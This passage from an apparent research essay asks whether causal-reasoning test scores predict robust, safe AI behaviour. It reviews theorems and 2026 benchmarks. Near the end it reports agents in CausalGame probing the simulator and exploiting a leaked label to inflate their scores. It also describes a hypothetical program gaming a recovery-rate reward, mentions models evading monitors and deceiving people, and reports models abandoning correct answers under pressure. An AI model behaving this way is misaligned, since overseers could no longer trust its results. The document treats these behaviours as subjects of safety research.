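A system that has to act needs more, and average effects may not be enough. As the hospital example showed, recovery rates alone can't reveal whether a treatment harms some patients while curing others. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proved in *Counterfactual harm* that standard machine learning algorithms, which can't reason about counterfactuals, are guaranteed to follow harmful policies after conditions shift. Using drug trial data, they also found that their counterfactual method chose less harmful doses than a method based on average treatment effect, and that these doses worked just as well.

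### What a robust agent must have learned

The best support for linking causal knowledge to new conditions is a theorem from Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes a decision in order to maximise some utility, in an environment whose variables form a causal graph. Conditions change through "local interventions", which set a variable to a fixed value or transform it without regard to the other variables. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is how far its average utility falls short of the best possible. The theorem has three main assumptions:

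- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility. Predicting an illness fits this assumption, but changing a patient's condition with a drug doesn't.
- Some change in conditions would change the best decision.
- The agent has low regret after every local intervention and every random mixture of them.

Given these assumptions, the agent's decisions are almost always enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the outcomes but not their average.

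An invented example shows how the proof works. A program guesses whether patients are severely ill and gets one point for each right guess. We give every patient strain A of a virus, then make a randomly chosen share q of them severely ill regardless of the strain's effect. If strain A alone makes a share p severely ill, the total share is q + (1 − q)p. The best guess changes from "mild" to "severe" when this total passes 0.5. If the program switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. We repeat the experiment with strain B, and if the program switches at q = 1/6, then p is 0.4 for that strain. We can tell from the guesses alone that the strain affects severity, and by how much. If the strain were only a marker of severity, the program would switch at the same point for both strains.

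We learn less from an imperfect program. If we allow it a regret of 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44 for strain A, so our estimate of p could be anything from 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt proved that for small regrets, the error in the recovered causal model grows in proportion to the regret. Because of this error, we may miss weak causal links.

They also proved a converse, that an approximately correct causal model of an environment is enough to find low-regret decisions after such changes, for any utility that depends on the environment's variables.

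### Why a good score doesn't prove robustness

The theorem assumes that a model is robust, meaning that it acts well after every local change, and concludes that the model has causal knowledge. To apply the theorem to a model that does well on CLadder, we would first have to show that the model is robust, which is what the safety argument tries to infer from its score.

The converse doesn't show that a model with a high causal test score will behave safely in new situations either, because it applies to an agent that knows the causal structure of its own environment and uses it. CLadder supplies a causal graph with each question, so a model could calculate perfectly and still be wrong about how diseases and drugs interact on a real ward. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To do well there without trial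 and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms, which is medical knowledge rather than a general skill at causal questions.

The theorem also does not imply that a single mechanism is responsible for causal reasoning. A robust agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but that information could be spread over many narrow rules, like those that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic.

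Some changes also fall outside the theorem. Richens and Everitt note that local interventions don't naturally represent new variables or selection bias. A new disease, for example, adds a variable, so even an agent that met all the theorem's conditions might handle it badly.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, as most real actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue goals with several steps. Their "world model" is a list of the probabilities of each next state after each action, which is less than a full causal model. If the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, on all goals with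 up to n steps, its choices determine each probability P to within

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 25 percentage points for goals of ten steps and 7.5 points for goals of 100. Nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from an agent's choices if the agent is good only at goals it can reach in one step. This is a reason to test models on long tasks as well as single questions. But the environment's rules never change in this theorem, so it applies to new goals in a familiar world.

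Competence at a narrower range of tasks supports a weaker conclusion. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, proves that an agent competent at a given range of multi-step tasks encodes a partial world model. The proof doesn't establish what the agent has learned about anything else.

### Same record, opposite decisions

Even an agent with perfect knowledge of the effects of its actions may be unpredictable in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that knows exactly how often each of two treatments works, and what blood pressure the patients have. It now has to treat people taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients have naturally. Two different world models fit everything the AI has seen and done so far, but they disagree about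 the new patients. The table gives the share of patients who do well:

| | Before the second drug | With it, in world model 1 | With it, in world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with world model 1 will choose treatment B for the new patients, and one with world model 2 will choose treatment A. The two world models differ only about the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. The records can't show how those patients would have done at the new level.

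We can sometimes rule out a decision. Suppose that 90% of patients already had the new blood pressure, and that 70% of all patients had it and did well on B, compared with 40% on A. The other 10% of patients could raise A's success rate to 50% at most, still below B's minimum of 70%, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

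These limits apply to an observer who has seen the agent only in the old conditions. Developers can do better by simulating the change and watching what the model does, but they can simulate only the changes they think of. For the rest, they need test performance to carry over to the new conditions.

### Do causal scores predict what agents do?

A test has criterion validity if its scores predict some outcome outside the test that people care about. A driving theory test would have it if people with higher marks had fewer accidents. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) argues that the usual rankings of AI agents by total score don't carry over to new settings, and proposes judging a ranking by its correlation with the ranking in settings outside the test. That check is useful for choosing between models, but the correlation could be perfect even if every model became dangerous in the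 new settings.

The closest thing to such a study for causal reasoning is ACED, a benchmark with two parts. In ACED-QUERY, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked agents causal questions about simulated systems they could request data from. In ACED-REPAIR, the output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or other system has dropped. The agent has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a fix. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement, and the agent must also explain the cause.

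Gemini 3.1 Pro got up to 90% on the main ACED-QUERY tasks but almost never succeeded at ACED-REPAIR. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate on ACED-REPAIR, 43%, although its best score on the main ACED-QUERY tasks was only 77%. Across the 12 models that did both parts, the correlation between the average score on the main ACED-QUERY tasks and the share of systems fixed in the first run was 0.13. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.48 to 0.65.

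The correlation is low largely because of the two GPT-6 models, and without them it is 0.56. Their ACED-QUERY scores may understate their ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with an agent design that split the work into separate stages and 77% with a simpler one, so the four-turn limit may have lowered its score more than any lack of causal knowledge did.

ACED-REPAIR also requires skills that no question-and-answer test covers. The GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90% of the time but tried a working fix only about half the time, often because they missed a second control or the right dose. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 41% in the first run to 56% when it could see its whole history instead of only its own notes. A script that ranked controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them fixed 51% of the systems, and GPT-6 Astra fixed 53%.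 Fixing a system is therefore weak evidence of causal understanding, so the benchmark also grades the explanation. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues warn against treating success in these simulations as evidence that an agent is ready for real use.

Causal understanding may matter most when conditions change. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 models design drones that must survive bad weather and enemy attacks. In one scenario, a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone, so most survivors have damaged antennas. An agent that strengthens the antenna in response makes things worse. The best model's drones survived 68% of the time, when 78–85% was possible. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the agent's written report, and even winning designs rarely came with a correct explanation. But of the four qualities graded in the reports, only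 causal reasoning predicted whether success during exploration carried over to the final evaluation. This is the most direct evidence that causal understanding helps agents generalise, although it depends on the few sessions that earned credit.

### Predicting AI scientists' success

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate measures of knowledge and reasoning predict how well agents do research. They gave three models questions about each of eight scientific domains, some on facts and some on the kinds of inference the research tasks required. They used item response theory to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. Then they used these estimates, along with features of the task and the software around the model, to predict success in more than 25,000 runs.

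Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the surrounding software for only 1.5%. So a short test can predict a good deal about how well an agent works. But the questions were written for the same domains as the tasks, and none came from a general causal test. The best-fitting version of the model let the effects of knowledge and reasoning differ between tasks, so the same gain in ability helped more in some domains than in others.

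With only three models, it is hard to separate reasoning from everything else that makes one model better than another. The study's summary attributes the 41.4% to the "base model", not to reasoning in particular. A larger study could follow Zhu's predictive approach and test whether causal scores improve on predictions from general benchmarks.

An average success rate can also hide unreliable behaviour. When identifying molecules and unknown ions, agents had a less than 5% chance of succeeding on all of four to six attempts. They ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs analysed in detail, and revised their conclusions after contrary evidence in only 26%. A correct result reached this way is weak evidence that the agent will solve the next problem.

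### Having a competence and using it

A model that can reason about causes may not do so when it matters. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is roughly what a model would succeed at if it tried, from a propensity, which is how it tends to behave. Most causal tests measure capability, because they present the problem to the model as a causal one.

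*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* shows that models can be much less cautious about causal claims when giving management advice than when writing academic analysis. The study used six scenarios in which the evidence was too weak for a causal conclusion. In one, a firm's staff took 40% less time to write reports after adopting AI, but the firm had changed its workflow at the same time. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) each responded 60 times to a request for academic analysis and 60 times to a request for management advice. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic responses were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the management advice.

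Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help justifying one, and only one of 200 responses was cautious. When the researcher then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", they added the missing caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

The study concludes that the request for advice suppressed a capability the models had. That is probably true of their ability to name confounders. But the academic prompt also asked for an analysis of causal relationships, so both successful conditions told the models what to look for. It may take a separate skill to notice, without a hint, that a business decision depends on a doubtful causal claim, and in practice that skill is often the one that matters. Six scenarios, all about companies adopting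 AI, are also too few to show how common the problem is.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, considers three explanations for a gap between what a model knows and what it does: it lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the relevant information without connecting it to its choice of action. The survey discusses models' reasoning about other people's beliefs, but the same explanations could apply to their reasoning about causes. The recovery after a hint fits the second explanation.

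Evidence from agents fits the third. *EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed 16 models videos of household tasks in which something had gone wrong earlier. At 151 points, the models had to choose the next action. In a separate question, they saw the correct action and had to identify the earlier event that made it necessary. Models that identified the cause were no more likely to choose the right action. Seeing the action may have made the cause easier to find, so the two questions don't test exactly the same knowledge. Adding a log of past actions to the video raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, but then adding written causes and consequences raised it by another 13. This suggests that part of the models' difficulty was in extracting causal information, not only in acting on it.

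Social pressure can also lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. Chang and Geng (2026) report in *RAudit* that models abandoned correct answers 30.1% of the time on causal questions and 2.1% on mathematics questions. But they put a wrong hint in the mathematics prompt and challenged the causal answer after the model had given it, which may explain some of the difference. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

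### Would a unified competence be reassuring?

If causal reasoning were one capability and a model reliably used it, the model's behaviour would be easier to predict. Someone who knew the model's goal and how it represented a hospital could work out what it would do on a new ward. If the model had separate tricks instead, they would also have to know which trick the new ward would trigger. A single capability would also let developers find a flaw with one test and correct it everywhere, although an undetected flaw would affect everything the model did.

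Low scores would also be more informative if causal reasoning were a single capability. A model that was bad at it would probably be bad at planning how to evade its monitors, so failing a causal test would be some evidence that the model wasn't dangerous. If the skills are separate, a model could fail CLadder and still be good at deceiving people. Even with a single capability, a low score would be reassuring only if the model had tried to do well.

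None of this improves a competent model's goals. Richens and Everitt's converse theorem applies to any utility, so the same causal model can be used for good or bad ends. Suppose a hospital rewards a program for the share of treated patients who recover. The program could treat only mildly ill patients, 90% of whom recover. Out of 1,000 patients, 450 of the 500 mild cases and 200 of the 500 untreated severe cases would then recover, for a total of 650, compared with 700 if everyone got the treatment. Better causal knowledge would help the program find this policy.

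Agents already exploit such gaps. In *CausalGame*, some agents with access to software tools probed the simulator and found a leaked label that identified the hidden scenario. This raised drone survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected trials, until the researchers fixed the leak. Finding out how the test worked took some skill, but the agents used that skill to raise their scores rather than to carry out the investigation the researchers had asked for.

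Models with greater general capability don't seem to have safer propensities. In *PropensityBench* (2025), models' safety scores correlated at only about 0.10 with their Chatbot Arena ratings. Those ratings measure general ability, so safety could correlate differently with causal reasoning.

Propensities need their own tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) develops a mathematical model for measuring them, which includes a standard item response model of capability as a special case. For causal reasoning, researchers could take language models that can all work out the effects of withholding treatment, offer each the hospital's reward, and record which still treat the severely ill patients.
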